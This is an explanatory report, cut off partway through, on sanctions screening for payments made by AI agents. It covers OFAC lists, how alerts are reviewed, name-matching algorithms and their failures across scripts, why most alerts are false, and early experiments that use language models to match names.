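# Sanctions and watchlist screening when AI agents pay on people's behalf

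## How sanctions screening works, and where it happens when an AI agent pays

Sanctions screening compares names with official lists of people, firms, ships and other parties with whom a government forbids or restricts dealings. Listed parties include terrorist groups and officials and companies of hostile states. Banks and payment firms screen their own customers and many of the payments they carry. Software first flags names that are close enough to a listed one, and a great many of the people it flags merely have a similar name. Staff then have to find out who the person is, which usually delays the payment.

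Firms designed this routine for payments that people make themselves. As of late 2026, several companies offer payment agents to the public. These are AI systems that start or complete a payment for a person or a firm. A bank may therefore have a question about a name in a payment that its customer delegated and is no longer watching. How much trouble that causes depends on which firm checks the name and what each firm knows about the people involved.

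### What is on the lists

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, names four sanctions authorities: the UN Security Council, the European Union, the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation and the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). A global bank may refuse to deal with anyone sanctioned by any of the four, while a small firm that works in one country may follow only that country's lists.

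OFAC keeps several lists with different consequences. The best known is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. A US bank that finds a name from this list in a payment must generally freeze the money. According to OFAC guidance revised on 9 September 2026, an entry can contain full and former names, aliases, nationality, date and place of birth, passport and tax numbers, addresses and, for companies, registration numbers. Fuller versions of the data add names in non-Latin scripts. An entry may concern a person, a business or a ship, according to a US Treasury reference card on the data. Some entries contain little more than a name, which gives a reviewer little to compare.

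OFAC classes some aliases as weak because they are so vague, and allows firms to leave them out of screening. The Wolfsberg Group's *Sanctions Screening Guidance* gives "Ahmed the Tall" as an example. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, published the guidance on 21 January 2019, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2019).

Sanctions also apply to parties that are not on any list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, even if the company is not listed. A firm that compares names will miss such a company unless it also knows who owns it. Other US sanctions cover whole countries or governments.

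Commercial screening products usually check other watchlists as well as sanctions lists. These include the FBI's Most Wanted List, the US Commerce Department's Entity List (which restricts exports), lists of politicians whom banks must watch for signs of corruption, and private lists that a bank or software vendor compiles. A match on the FBI's list does not by itself forbid a payment. OFAC therefore advises firms to first establish which list an alert comes from, and it gives no guidance on matches to other agencies' lists.

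### Checking customers and checking payments

Customer screening means checking a firm's own customers against the lists, at sign-up and again as the lists or the customers' details change. If the data change often, a firm may screen daily. The Wolfsberg Group recommends that banks also screen employees, suppliers and the owners of corporate customers. A firm is fairly well placed to check its customers because it has already collected their dates of birth, addresses and identity documents.

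Payment screening checks the parties named in a payment before it goes through. The software screens the names of the payer and payee, the banks along the route, addresses, and the free-text line that states the payment's purpose. These data are less detailed than what a firm has on its own customers, because the payee is normally another firm's customer.

Banks do not screen every payment before completing it. The Wolfsberg Group describes this screening as common practice for cross-border payments but often unnecessary for domestic ones, because the banks at both ends have already screened their own customers under the same national rules. Purchases by payment agents are often small and domestic, so for many of them the only name checks are those that the firms at either end already ran on their customers.

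### From alert to outcome

The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the firm. An alert is a possible match that nobody has resolved yet. It is a false match if it concerns someone other than the listed person. A missed match is a listed person whom the process lets through. Sanctions law largely imposes strict liability, which means a firm can face a civil penalty for a forbidden payment even if it did not know about the breach or intend it. Firms therefore have a strong reason to set the threshold low and accept false matches.

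Suppose Anna, a bank customer in Chicago, wires a $220 deposit to Giorgi Beridze, who runs a guest house in Tbilisi. Both people are invented, but Beridze is a very common surname in Georgia. Suppose the SDN List also includes a man with nearly the same name. The match score passes the threshold, so the software raises an alert and the bank holds the wire.

The alert goes to first-level review, where an employee quickly compares the payment with the list entry and either clears the alert or escalates it. Some alerts take very little time. OFAC gives the example of a person whose name resembles that of a listed ship, and a match on the surname alone is also weak. Anna's payment is harder because the list entry gives a date of birth and a passport number, while the wire gives a name, an address in Tbilisi and an account number. The reviewer cannot tell from the wire whether this is the listed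 Beridze.

In second-level review, an investigator looks more fully into the cases the first reviewer escalates. The investigator asks for the missing facts, in this case a copy of Beridze's identity card, and getting it through Anna or Beridze's own bank is the slow part. Allen and Hatfield list delays from manual review and harm to customers among the problems that false matches cause. OFAC still expects firms to do this work. In an older answer to firms, *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?*, it warned that software flags transactions unrelated to OFAC's targets and that "human intervention becomes critical" at that point.

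The identity card shows that the guest-house owner is 27 years younger than the listed man. OFAC's guidance allows a firm to go ahead once it can "reasonably determine the match is not valid", so the bank clears the alert, records its reasons and releases the money. At some banks a second employee must approve the decision. The bank may also add Beridze to a list of known false matches, so that Anna's next payment to him does not raise the same alert.

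If the details had matched, the bank would have checked whether a licence or exemption allowed the payment. Without one, it would have had to block the funds, which means freezing them in a separate interest-bearing account. Anna would not get her $220 back, because under US rules a listed party's wire is property that the bank must hold. Firms instead reject a payment, meaning they refuse and return it, when sanctions forbid the transaction but no blocked person has an interest in the money, as with some payments that involve a sanctioned country. Firms must report both blocked and rejected payments to OFAC within 10 business days.

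OFAC used to tell firms to phone its hotline when several details matched. Since revising its guidance in September 2026, it says that it does not confirm matches or false matches, and firms must decide for themselves on the evidence they can gather.

### The same deposit by card, with and without an agent

Now suppose Anna pays the deposit by typing her card number into the guest house's booking page. The guest house's payment provider, the firm that accepts cards on its behalf, sends a request through the card network to Anna's card issuer, which approves or declines it. The request contains very little about Beridze. *Issuing for agents*, the US payments company Stripe's documentation for businesses that issue cards to AI agents, shows a sample request with the seller's trading name, category code, city and country, and the amount, but not the owner's name or date of birth. The business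 issuing the card has two seconds by default to respond before preset rules decide.

Nobody can investigate a name in two seconds, so the checks that matter on a card payment usually happen earlier, when the issuer screens Anna as its customer and the payment provider screens Beridze as its own. If a later change to a list raises an alert about Beridze, his provider can hold his payouts and ask him for documents. If the alert is about Anna, her issuer can call her. Each firm can question a customer it already knows, and Anna is at the keyboard when she pays.

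When an agent pays, two more firms join the payment chain. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can pay through Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. If the seller accepts Link, Muse uses a payment method the user has saved there; for other sellers, Link issues a single-use card number. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* that the agent runs on its own machine in Meta's cloud, has its own web browser, and cannot see the user's passwords or payment methods. Meta keeps a record of the agent's actions that the user can inspect.

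Anna asks the agent to find and book a room in Tbilisi. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the steps for a seller without Link. The agent sends Link a request with the amount, the seller's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters for Anna to read. She has 30 minutes to approve the request. Link then supplies the one-time card, with a billing name and address, and the agent enters it on the booking page. The payment goes through the guest house's provider and the card network as before, while Link charges Anna's saved card or account.

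| Party | What it holds | Whose name it checks as a customer | What it can answer if a firm holds the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (user) | Her identity documents; her reason for the trip | Nobody's | Who she is and what the money is for; perhaps nothing about the host, whom the agent found |
| Meta (agent provider) | Her instructions; the record of the agent's actions; no card details | Anna's, if anyone's; it does not carry the payment | Why the agent chose this seller |
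| Link (wallet) | Her account, saved cards and addresses; the seller's name and web address; her approval | Anna's | What she approved, and when |
| Anna's card issuer | Her full identity; brief details of the charge | Anna's | Who Anna is; almost nothing about Beridze |
| Guest house's payment provider | Beridze's identity and bank details; the billing name on the card | Beridze's | Who Beridze is |

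When an agent pays, firms have to ask questions about a name by a different route, although the names and the firms that know most about them are the same. Beridze's provider cannot contact Anna's agent, and the agent has no identity document for Anna or Beridze. Anna may have approved the purchase on a screen that showed only the guest house's trading name, then put her phone away.

A hold also looks different from the agent's side. Stripe defines ten statuses for a purchase request, and none is specific to a sanctions review. The nearest are a failed payment, a request that the user verify her identity, and an instruction to contact Link's support staff. After an identity check or a call to support, the agent has to create a new request. In Stripe's sample, the one-time card expires twelve hours after the request, so it would expire during a longer review. A bank that holds a wire keeps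 the payment pending while it investigates, but an agent's card purchase is likely to fail and have to be restarted, possibly without anyone telling Anna why.

Other products divide the work differently. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the user reviews the items and the total and then passes a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token that stands in for the real card (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). Each approval creates a simple form of mandate, which is a recorded permission for what a payment agent may buy or pay and up to what limit. The seller still handles returns and customer service. With PayBox, from the cryptocurrency firm MoonPay, the user adds money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency, and a Claude or ChatGPT agent spends it, according to Fortune (2026).

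Financial firms have started to ask about the agent as well as the people. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, asked, "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Gordon (2026) reports in *'Know your agent'* that Ant's payments arm is working with Mastercard and Visa on a common way to recognise trusted agents. Answers to Bian's questions would help a bank trace a payment back to Anna, but would not help it tell one Giorgi Beridze from another.

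### How widely people already use payment agents

The clearest figures on consumer use are for Meta's Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set it up in the six weeks after its launch on 8 September (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them use it every day. Shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase is over $200. Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

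OpenAI's agents, called dots, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, including those in the UK and the European Economic Area, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's wallet started with only US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. Its potential audience is still large, because ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

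*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has announced that it will block them from booking tickets. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for a fraudulent one, so a declined payment may have nothing to do with sanctions.

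For now, the main consumer products ask a person to approve each purchase, so someone can be reached at about the time the payment goes through. That may change. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval, and OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely. But in Daly (2026), *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments firm FinteqHub, says agents will be limited to payments a person has already approved until payment and anti-fraud systems can recognise them.

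## How software compares names, and why most alerts are false

The software that held Anna's wire to Giorgi Beridze first tidied the text of his name and selected list entries to compare it with. It then scored how similar each entry was and raised an alert because a score reached the bank's threshold. The software would also have had to convert his name to Latin letters if it had arrived in Georgian script, and it could have compared birth dates if the wire had included one. Oracle's *Matching Guide*, the manual for a compliance product that banks use, covers preparation, grouping and matching in the same order.

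### Preparing the text

Cleaning usually means putting the name in capitals and removing accents, punctuation and titles. "Müller, Dr. Jörg" becomes MULLER JORG. But a German clerk may write the same surname as MUELLER, and removing the accent from the Spanish surname Peña gives Pena, a different surname.

Company names need more work, because the legal form can be longer than the name itself. OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctions lists and free software for searching it, replaces legal forms with shared labels. Its software treats the Russian abbreviation "OAO", "Joint Stock Company" and the German "Aktiengesellschaft" as the same thing, according to OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025). This matters because the US list has an entry for "LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY PROMLOGISTIKA", while a Russian invoice would more likely say "OOO Promlogistika". OpenSanctions'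 *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) gives the US entry as an example of a translated prefix.

Transliteration is harder because the software often receives a name that someone has already put into Latin letters, perhaps a passport office, a bank clerk or the person concerned, and nothing in the payment shows which system they followed. When the software converts the name itself, it can apply fixed rules letter by letter. OpenSanctions does this only for languages where the rules give reliable results. For the others, it compares names in their original script and relies on a dictionary of known equivalents, which it built from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The dictionary holds over 161,000 given and family names with 1.16 million spellings. Its entry for the Arabic name Abd al-Karim lists 23 spellings in eight scripts, 13 of them in Latin letters.

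A dictionary covers only the names that someone has put in it. OpenSanctions' software guide, *Tuning the matching algorithm*, warns that error rates rise when the software compares names across writing systems, and lists Arabic, Burmese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and many Indian languages. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. For most of these pairs, OpenSanctions analysts had judged whether the two records matched. In 3.8% of the pairs, a small but not negligible share, one name was in Latin letters and the other was not.

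### Finding candidates

A bank that compares the payee of each of a million payments with 50,000 listed names and aliases would need 50 billion comparisons. Software avoids this with a candidate search, which quickly picks out the few entries worth comparing closely. A common method is to index every name by its short runs of letters. ABDURRAHMAN and ABDALRAHMAN, two spellings of one Arabic name, share five of their nine three-letter runs (ABD, RAH, AHM, HMA and MAN), which is enough for a search on one spelling to find the other. The index can also include identity numbers and phone numbers.

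Software can also search for names using embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network computes from text. The network is trained to give similar texts similar numbers, so software can measure how close two names are by the angle between their lists. This can link names that share few or no letters, such as the same name written in two scripts. OpenSanctions considers embeddings excellent for finding candidates but poorly suited to ruling out false matches. They also make it hard to explain to a regulator why the software flagged somebody.

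Firms keep the candidate search loose because a listed person it misses is never scored, so no later setting can recover the match. The drawback is that true and false matches among the remaining candidates tend to look alike, which makes them hard to tell apart at the scoring step. In the pairs that Smith and colleagues examined, the median number of matching fields was four for records of the same person or organisation and three for records of different ones.

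### Scoring the similarity

The best-known measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. To get a percentage, software commonly divides by the length of the longer text:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer text)

ABDURRAHMAN and ABDALRAHMAN differ by two edits (U to A, and R to L) in 11 letters, so they score 1 − 2/11, or 82%. The names of two different people, MARIAM HADDAD and MARIAN HADDAD, differ by one edit in 13 characters (counting the space) and score 92%.

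Edit distance gives every substitution the same weight, whether the two letters sound nearly alike or not at all. It also depends on length. OpenSanctions gives the example of Sparkles Business Corporation and Sporks Business Corporation, which score 89% because the two long generic words are identical. Once the software sets those words aside, its score for Sparkles and Sporks falls to 50%. (Dividing by the longer word gives 63%, since products differ in how they turn edits into a percentage.)

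Jaro-Winkler works from the characters that two texts have in common. Two identical characters count as matching if they stand at nearly the same place. The allowed gap is half the length of the longer text, rounded down, minus one. If *m* is the number of matching characters and *t* is half the number of them that come in a different order, then:

Jaro = ⅓ × (*m* ÷ length of text A + *m* ÷ length of text B + (*m* − *t*) ÷ *m*)

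Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × *p* × (1 − Jaro)

Here *p* is the number of opening letters the two texts share, up to four. The second formula gives a higher score to texts that begin the same way, on the theory that people make fewer mistakes at the start of a name. For MARIAM HADDAD and MARIAN HADDAD, 12 of the 13 characters match, all in order. The Jaro score is 94.9%, and the shared opening (*p* = 4) raises it to 96.9%.

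Token-based scores compare names word by word (a token is a word). The token sort method puts the words in alphabetical order before it counts edits, so GIORGI BERIDZE and BERIDZE GIORGI, which plain edit distance scores very low, become identical. The token set method also compares the words that both names contain, so a name without its middle name still scores 100% against the full version. That helps when forms leave out middle names, but it also means that any short name fully matches every longer name that contains it.

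Phonetic codes approximate how a name sounds. Soundex, the oldest in common use, keeps the first letter, ignores vowels, and turns up to three later consonants into digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound similar. M and N share a digit, so MARIAM and MARIAN both become M650. Abdurrahman and Abdulrahman get different codes because R and L have different digits.

| Method | ABDURRAHMAN and ABDALRAHMAN (one name) | MARIAM HADDAD and MARIAN HADDAD (two people) |
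|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 82% | 92% |
| Jaro-Winkler | 85% or 86%, depending on rounding | 97% |
| Soundex | A136 and A134: different | M650 H330 for both: same |

All three methods rate the two different people as more alike than the two spellings of one name.

OFAC's public search page, Sanctions List Search, uses two algorithms, Jaro-Winkler and Soundex. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, it first compares the whole name with each listed name using Jaro-Winkler. It then splits the name into parts, compares each part using both algorithms, and combines the results into a second score. The user sees the higher of the two scores. An upgrade in January 2021 kept both algorithms and added a new one, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021). Allen and Hatfield list edit distance as a third method alongside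 Jaro-Winkler and phonetic matching.

OFAC provides its search page for people looking up names by hand and asks firms not to run automated systems through it. A bank's own software may combine the same matching methods differently, so a name that scores 88 on OFAC's page may score well above or below that at the bank.

### How naming customs defeat the score

The methods above measure how similar two pieces of text are. They work acceptably for typing errors, the kind of difference edit distance suits best, but many differences between names have other causes.

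Arabic script leaves out most short vowels, so anyone who writes an Arabic name in Latin letters has to supply them. People do this differently in Cairo, Algiers and Istanbul, so the same name can appear as Abdul Karim, Abdelkarim or Abdülkerim. Cyrillic includes vowels, but the Latin spelling depends on the language of the person converting the name. The Russian surname Щукин is Shchukin in English and Schtschukin in German. These spellings are 73% similar by edit distance, so a threshold of 80% or 85% would miss the match.

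Chinese names mostly cause the opposite error, in which different names match. Pinyin, the standard romanisation, reduces a great many characters to a few hundred syllables, and most records drop the marks that show tone. 李伟, 李薇 and 黎伟 are different names, and the last has a different surname, but all three appear in a payment message as Li Wei. They score 100% against one another, so no threshold can separate them. Morgan Lewis, an international law firm, warns that missed matches also become much more likely when firms screen Chinese parties by an English name alone.

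Older or regional spellings add to this. *Challenges of Name String Comparisons*, a post by the payments company Tipalti, gives the example of the surname 习, which is written Xi in pinyin and sounds like "Shee" to an English speaker. Xi and Shi are 33% similar by edit distance, and Soundex gives them different codes because it always keeps the first letter. Tipalti's solution is to treat them as equivalent, but this can cause false matches because Shi is also the normal spelling of several other Chinese surnames.

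Patronymics, names formed from the father's given name, cause both missed matches and false alerts. Sergey Ivanovich Petrov has his patronymic on his passport but may well leave it out of a web form, and "Sergey Petrov" scores only 57% against the full name. Sergey Ivanovich Perov, who may be unrelated, scores 96%, because the two names share a long patronymic and differ by only one letter. Particles such as the Dutch *van der* or the Arabic *al-* have a similar but smaller effect. VAN DER MEER and VANDERMEER are the same surname written two ways and score 83%, while ANNA VAN DER MEER and ANNA VAN DER VEER have different surnames and score 94%.

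A more careful program sorts the parts of a name by type before comparing them. iDenfy, an identity-checking company, labels each word as a first name, middle name, surname or initial, recognises patronymics, and penalises a mismatch in the surname more heavily than one elsewhere. This works only if the labels are correct. Spanish people customarily have two surnames, normally with the father's first, and María García López is usually called María García in daily life. A program that takes the last word as the surname will compare López with García and apply its heaviest penalty, even though both names belong to the same woman. Picasso, born Ruiz y Picasso, instead became famous under his second surname, which was his mother's.

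Single names cause trouble because many systems require two. Many Indonesians have only one name, as the former presidents Sukarno and Suharto did. A form that requires two names may record such a person as "Suharto Suharto", or with a placeholder such as "FNU", for "first name unknown". If the system accepts a single name and the software uses token-set matching, that name matches every longer name that contains it as a word.

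Chinese, Hungarian and Japanese names start with the family name, and many countries' passports print the surname first whatever the custom. Sorting the words in each name before comparing them removes differences in order for most people, but it also makes Li Wei identical to Wei Li, who may be someone with the surname Wei (魏) and the given name Li.

Even software that compared names perfectly would raise false alerts, because many people share the same name. Smith and colleagues found two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They come from different towns and have different fathers and national identity numbers. OpenSanctions' earlier matching program, which looked at names, dates and other fields, still gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1. An unlisted person called Khalid Mehmood would raise the same alert.

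An exact match is stronger evidence when the name is rare. If only three people in the world have a listed person's name, including that person, only two others could be mistaken for them, but if 50,000 people have it, a match is barely evidence. Edit distance and Jaro-Winkler don't account for rarity, but some commercial products do. According to *How the Search Algorithm Works* by ComplyAdvantage, a screening company, its search engine gives an exact match more weight the rarer the name is.

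### What a birth date or an identity number adds

Suppose 5,000 living adults have the same name as a listed man, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. If the bank knows only the name, the payee could be any of them. About 83 of them were born in the same year as the listed man. There are nearly 22,000 possible dates of birth, so there is only about a 20% chance that any of the others shares his full date. A match on name and full date of birth is therefore strong evidence, and a birth date decades away from the listed one, like the guest-house owner's, normally rules the person out.

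Comparing dates of birth works only if the dates are accurate. Some list entries give only an approximate year or several possible dates, and officials in countries without full birth registration sometimes record 1 January for everyone whose birthday they do not know. A shared birthday of 1 January is therefore much weaker evidence that two records describe the same person than a shared birthday of 17 August.

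An identity number is better still, since the issuing authority means each number to belong to one person. Software usually requires numbers to match exactly. *How Does the Search Work*, a help page from the screening firm Castellum, explains that allowing one wrong character in a six-character number would make 210 other numbers count as matches, because each position can hold any of 36 letters and digits. OFAC's search page also requires an exact match for numbers, and OFAC advises searching both with and without hyphens and other punctuation. A different passport number is weaker evidence of a different person than a different national identity number is, because people get a new passport number when they renew.

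Many firms combine these details into a single weighted score. Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, describe a common practice in the Netherlands of giving the name 70% of the weight and the date and place of birth 15% each, with no partial credit for a near miss on either. With a threshold of 85, this can change the result for both of the earlier pairs. If the customer called Abdurrahman has the same date and place of birth as the listed Abdalrahman, the total is 0.7 × 82 + 30, or about 87, and the software correctly raises an alert that the name alone would not have caused. Mariam Haddad's date and place of birth differ from Marian Haddad's, so her total is 0.7 × 92, or about 64, and the software avoids the false alert that her name alone would have caused.

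Scoring dates and places of birth can also cause the software to miss a listed person. If a clerk mistyped the date of birth and the place of birth is missing, a listed person whose name matches exactly would score only 70, which is below the threshold. Firms need a rule for blank fields, and it is usually sensible to leave them out of the calculation rather than count them as mismatches. Payment messages seldom contain either field, however, so this kind of scoring mostly helps with customer screening.

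### Choosing the threshold

OFAC does not recommend a threshold. It told users of its search page to set their own according to their assessment of the risk (OFAC, 2014), and it has kept that answer in later versions. Many firms settle on around 80. Most customers of one Thomson Reuters product set it at 80%, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*. OpenSanctions' default is 0.7, and its guide suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for firms that want fewer false matches.

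Match scores are not comparable across products. OpenSanctions offers several algorithms, and one produces scores so much lower than its predecessor's that the guide suggests a threshold of 0.5. Huddleston (2019), writing about software that links financial records to terrorist networks, found no academic consensus on what Jaro-Winkler score should count as a likely match, and observed that users often pick a threshold with little justification.

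With edit distance and a threshold of 85, the software fails to match the two spellings of Abdurrahman, which score 82%, but flags Mariam Haddad, who scores 92%. Lowering the threshold to 80 catches Abdurrahman but still flags Mariam, along with everyone else who scores in the low eighties. Raising it to 95 stops flagging Mariam but still misses Abdurrahman. No threshold gets both right, because the wrong pair scores higher than the right one. Allen and Hatfield found the same weakness in a controlled test, where these methods on average scored wrong near-matches about as high as right ones.

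### Why nearly every alert concerns an innocent person

Better scoring would reduce false matches, but most alerts would still be false because listed people make up a tiny share of those who send and receive money. Even software that rarely flags an innocent person will raise far more alerts about innocent people than about listed ones.

The following figures are invented for illustration. A bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 10 involve a listed person. The software detects 95% of those 10, which is 9.5 on average. It also raises a false alert on 1% of the other 999,990 payments, which is almost exactly 10,000. The reviewers receive about 10,010 alerts, and roughly 1 in 1,000 is real. The general formula is:

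share of alerts that are real = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of payments that involve a listed person (the base rate), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alert rate. When *b* is as small as 1 in 100,000, *f* dominates the result. To make half of the alerts real, the bank in this example would have to cut its false-alert rate from 1 in 100 payments to about 1 in 105,000. A perfect detection rate would barely help. It would add half a real alert to the 10,000 false ones.

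Moving the threshold changes *d* and *f* together. The table uses the same million payments, with invented rates for a loose, a medium and a strict setting.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alert rate | Alerts | Listed payments missed (of 10) | Alerts per real match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 99% | 5% | about 50,000 | 0.1 | about 5,050 |
| 85 | 95% | 1% | about 10,000 | 0.5 | about 1,050 |
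| 95 | 70% | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 3 | about 140 |

Loosening the setting from 95 to 85 gives the bank 9,000 more alerts and catches 2.5 more listed payments, or 3,600 alerts for each extra payment caught. Loosening it further to 75 adds 40,000 alerts and catches 0.4 more, or 100,000 for each. A bank that faces strict liability may still choose the looser setting, especially as part of the burden falls on the people it flags. Over 99% of alerts are false even at the strictest setting.

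The same calculation applies to customer screening, with customers in place of payments, although the extra data on each customer allow a much lower false-alert rate. If agents lead people to make more and smaller payments, and banks screen each one, the number of false alerts grows with the number of payments even if no more money goes to listed people. These alerts would fall mostly on people whose names resemble listed ones. Such a person can raise an alert on every payment until the bank records the match as false, while most other people never raise any.

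### Where the "over 90%" figure comes from

Articles about sanctions screening routinely state that more than 90% of alerts are false. Kim and Yang make this claim twice in a consultancy-funded study without citing a source.

The figure has a longer history in transaction monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns in a customer's activity, such as a run of cash deposits just under a reporting limit. This is a different control from sanctions screening and uses different data. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, Furst's 2017 guest post for the fraud-detection company DataVisor, credits the accounting firm PwC with an estimate that 90 to 95% of transaction monitoring alerts are false. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives a similar figure for transaction monitoring, over 90% at most banks. The number may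 well be right about money-laundering alerts, but it is not evidence about name matching.

The best official figures for sanctions screening itself come from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), prepared for a law on instant payments, which are euro transfers that reach the payee within ten seconds. Payment firms reported alerts on between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments, and as many as 99.8% of those alerts were false. An alert usually meant that the payment failed or went by a slower route. Each percentage point of rejections meant that about 150,000 payments did not reach the payee as intended.

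The Commission's evidence is thin. Only 11 firms supplied rejection rates, which averaged 3.5%. The firms counted their own false matches and had a reason to emphasize them, since the Commission estimated that its preferred reform would save the industry between €5.5 billion and €7.6 billion a year. In a factsheet, the European Commission (2022) left out these qualifications and stated that 9.4% of cross-border instant payments "get rejected" and that 99.8% of the rejections are wrong. The 9.4% figure was the highest rate that any firm reported.

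Vendors give similar numbers. The screening company GSS estimates that 5 to 15% of payments raise an alert and that over 99.6% of those alerts are false, according to the financial technology site FF News. GSS sells a remedy for false matches, so its estimate needs the same caution.

The true share of false alerts may be even higher than 99.8%. If 3.5% of a bank's instant payments raised alerts and 0.2% of those alerts were real, then 70 payments in every million would involve a listed person. That seems high for transfers between European accounts whose holders the banks have already screened. The two percentages come from different sets of answers, so this calculation is only a rough check, but it suggests that some of the alerts firms counted as real were not confirmed matches with a sanctions list. On this evidence, "over 90%" is almost certainly true of sanctions alerts but greatly understates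 the problem. A reviewer would find one real match in every ten alerts at 90%, but only one in 500 at 99.8%.

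## Experiments on matching names across scripts and spellings

Letter-counting software rates Mariam Haddad and Marian Haddad, two different women, as more alike than two spellings of Abdurrahman. Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, may do better on such pairs because their training text contains many names in many spellings. Since September 2025, researchers have tested them on company names, full records from sanctions lists and names written in Indian scripts. The models mostly produced far fewer false matches than the older methods, but the results conflict on missed matches, which can lead to a penalty for a bank.

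### Company names and street addresses

Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. They paired each one with an identical copy, a harmless variation, a similar name or address that belongs to someone else, and a random entry, for a total of 2,756 pairs. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the variations, and the researchers reviewed them in small batches.

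Eight language models, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, rated every pair from 0 to 100. The researchers compared them with edit distance, Jaro-Winkler, the two token methods and a "weighted ratio", which runs several text comparisons and keeps the highest adjusted score. They also cleaned the text, for example by writing out "Ltd" as "limited". The weighted ratio on cleaned text was the best of the older methods.

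At thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models on average raised 92% fewer false matches than the weighted ratio and found 11% more true ones. The smaller models raised 80% fewer false matches and also found 11% more true ones. The 11% is a relative increase, not a gain of 11 percentage points.

Much of the models' apparent advantage in detection came from recognising abbreviations, which a bank can do with a short table of abbreviations. On raw text, the models found 40% more true matches than the average of the four simpler methods, but only about 17% more on cleaned text. Cleaning the text hardly changed the models' reduction in false matches.

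The choice of threshold also mattered less for the models. Most of their scores fell below 10 for wrong pairs and above 90 for right ones, so a bank could set a strict threshold and still miss few true matches.

If the 92% cut applied to the hypothetical bank in the previous section, its 10,000 false alerts would fall to about 800. The bank would have fewer than 10 real alerts, so nearly 99% of its alerts would still be false.

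There are good reasons to doubt that the figure would carry over. Allen and Hatfield left personal names out of the test because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them, which they considered beyond the scope of the study. They chose the ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the UK and the US) because they could check the data themselves. All ten use the Latin alphabet, while the languages most represented on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well screening would work for a payee like Giorgi Beridze.

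### Sending only the uncertain cases to a model

The larger language models in the study were roughly 25,000 times slower than the older methods, taking three minutes on average for 400 comparisons instead of about seven milliseconds. Cloud providers also limited these models to between 200 and 800 requests a minute. A bank that screens a million payments a day handles about 700 a minute, so even one comparison per payment could exceed the limit.

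Allen and Hatfield's answer is a cascade, in which cheap methods settle the easy cases:

1. If the two texts are identical, the score is 100.
2. If they differ, the program calculates the weighted ratio. A ratio below 45 becomes a score of 0, and a ratio above 98 becomes 100.
3. Any pair in between goes to a language model, which supplies the score.

Mellat and Mellot fall in the middle, so a model would judge them. The cascade cut the larger models' average time by 45%, from 180 seconds to 99, with virtually the same accuracy. It took 49 seconds with the fastest of those models, about an eighth of a second per pair. At that speed, a program could check about 16 candidates, one after another, in the two seconds Stripe gives a business by default to approve a card payment.

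The time saved depends partly on the design of the test. Half of the pairs were identical copies or random entries, which the first two steps can usually settle, and the saving was close to half. In a live system, the candidate search would already have removed the random entries, so a larger share of the remaining pairs might need a model. The researchers also chose the limits of 45 and 98 based on results from their own data, so a bank would have to set its own from past alerts.

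Both shortcuts can fail on personal names. The Cyrillic spelling Щукин and the Latin spelling Shchukin share no characters, so their weighted ratio is 0 and the program would rule out a match before the pair reached a model. Two different men called Li Wei would score 100 and be matched at the first step, again without a model. To use the cascade for people, a bank would need to convert names to a common script first and check identical names against other details, such as date of birth.

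### Full records from sanctions lists

Smith and colleagues tested entity resolution rather than name matching alone. Each method compared two records, typically with about five completed fields each, and decided whether they described the same person or organisation. The rule-based method was OpenSanctions' earlier matching program, which combines 18 similarity measures into one score.

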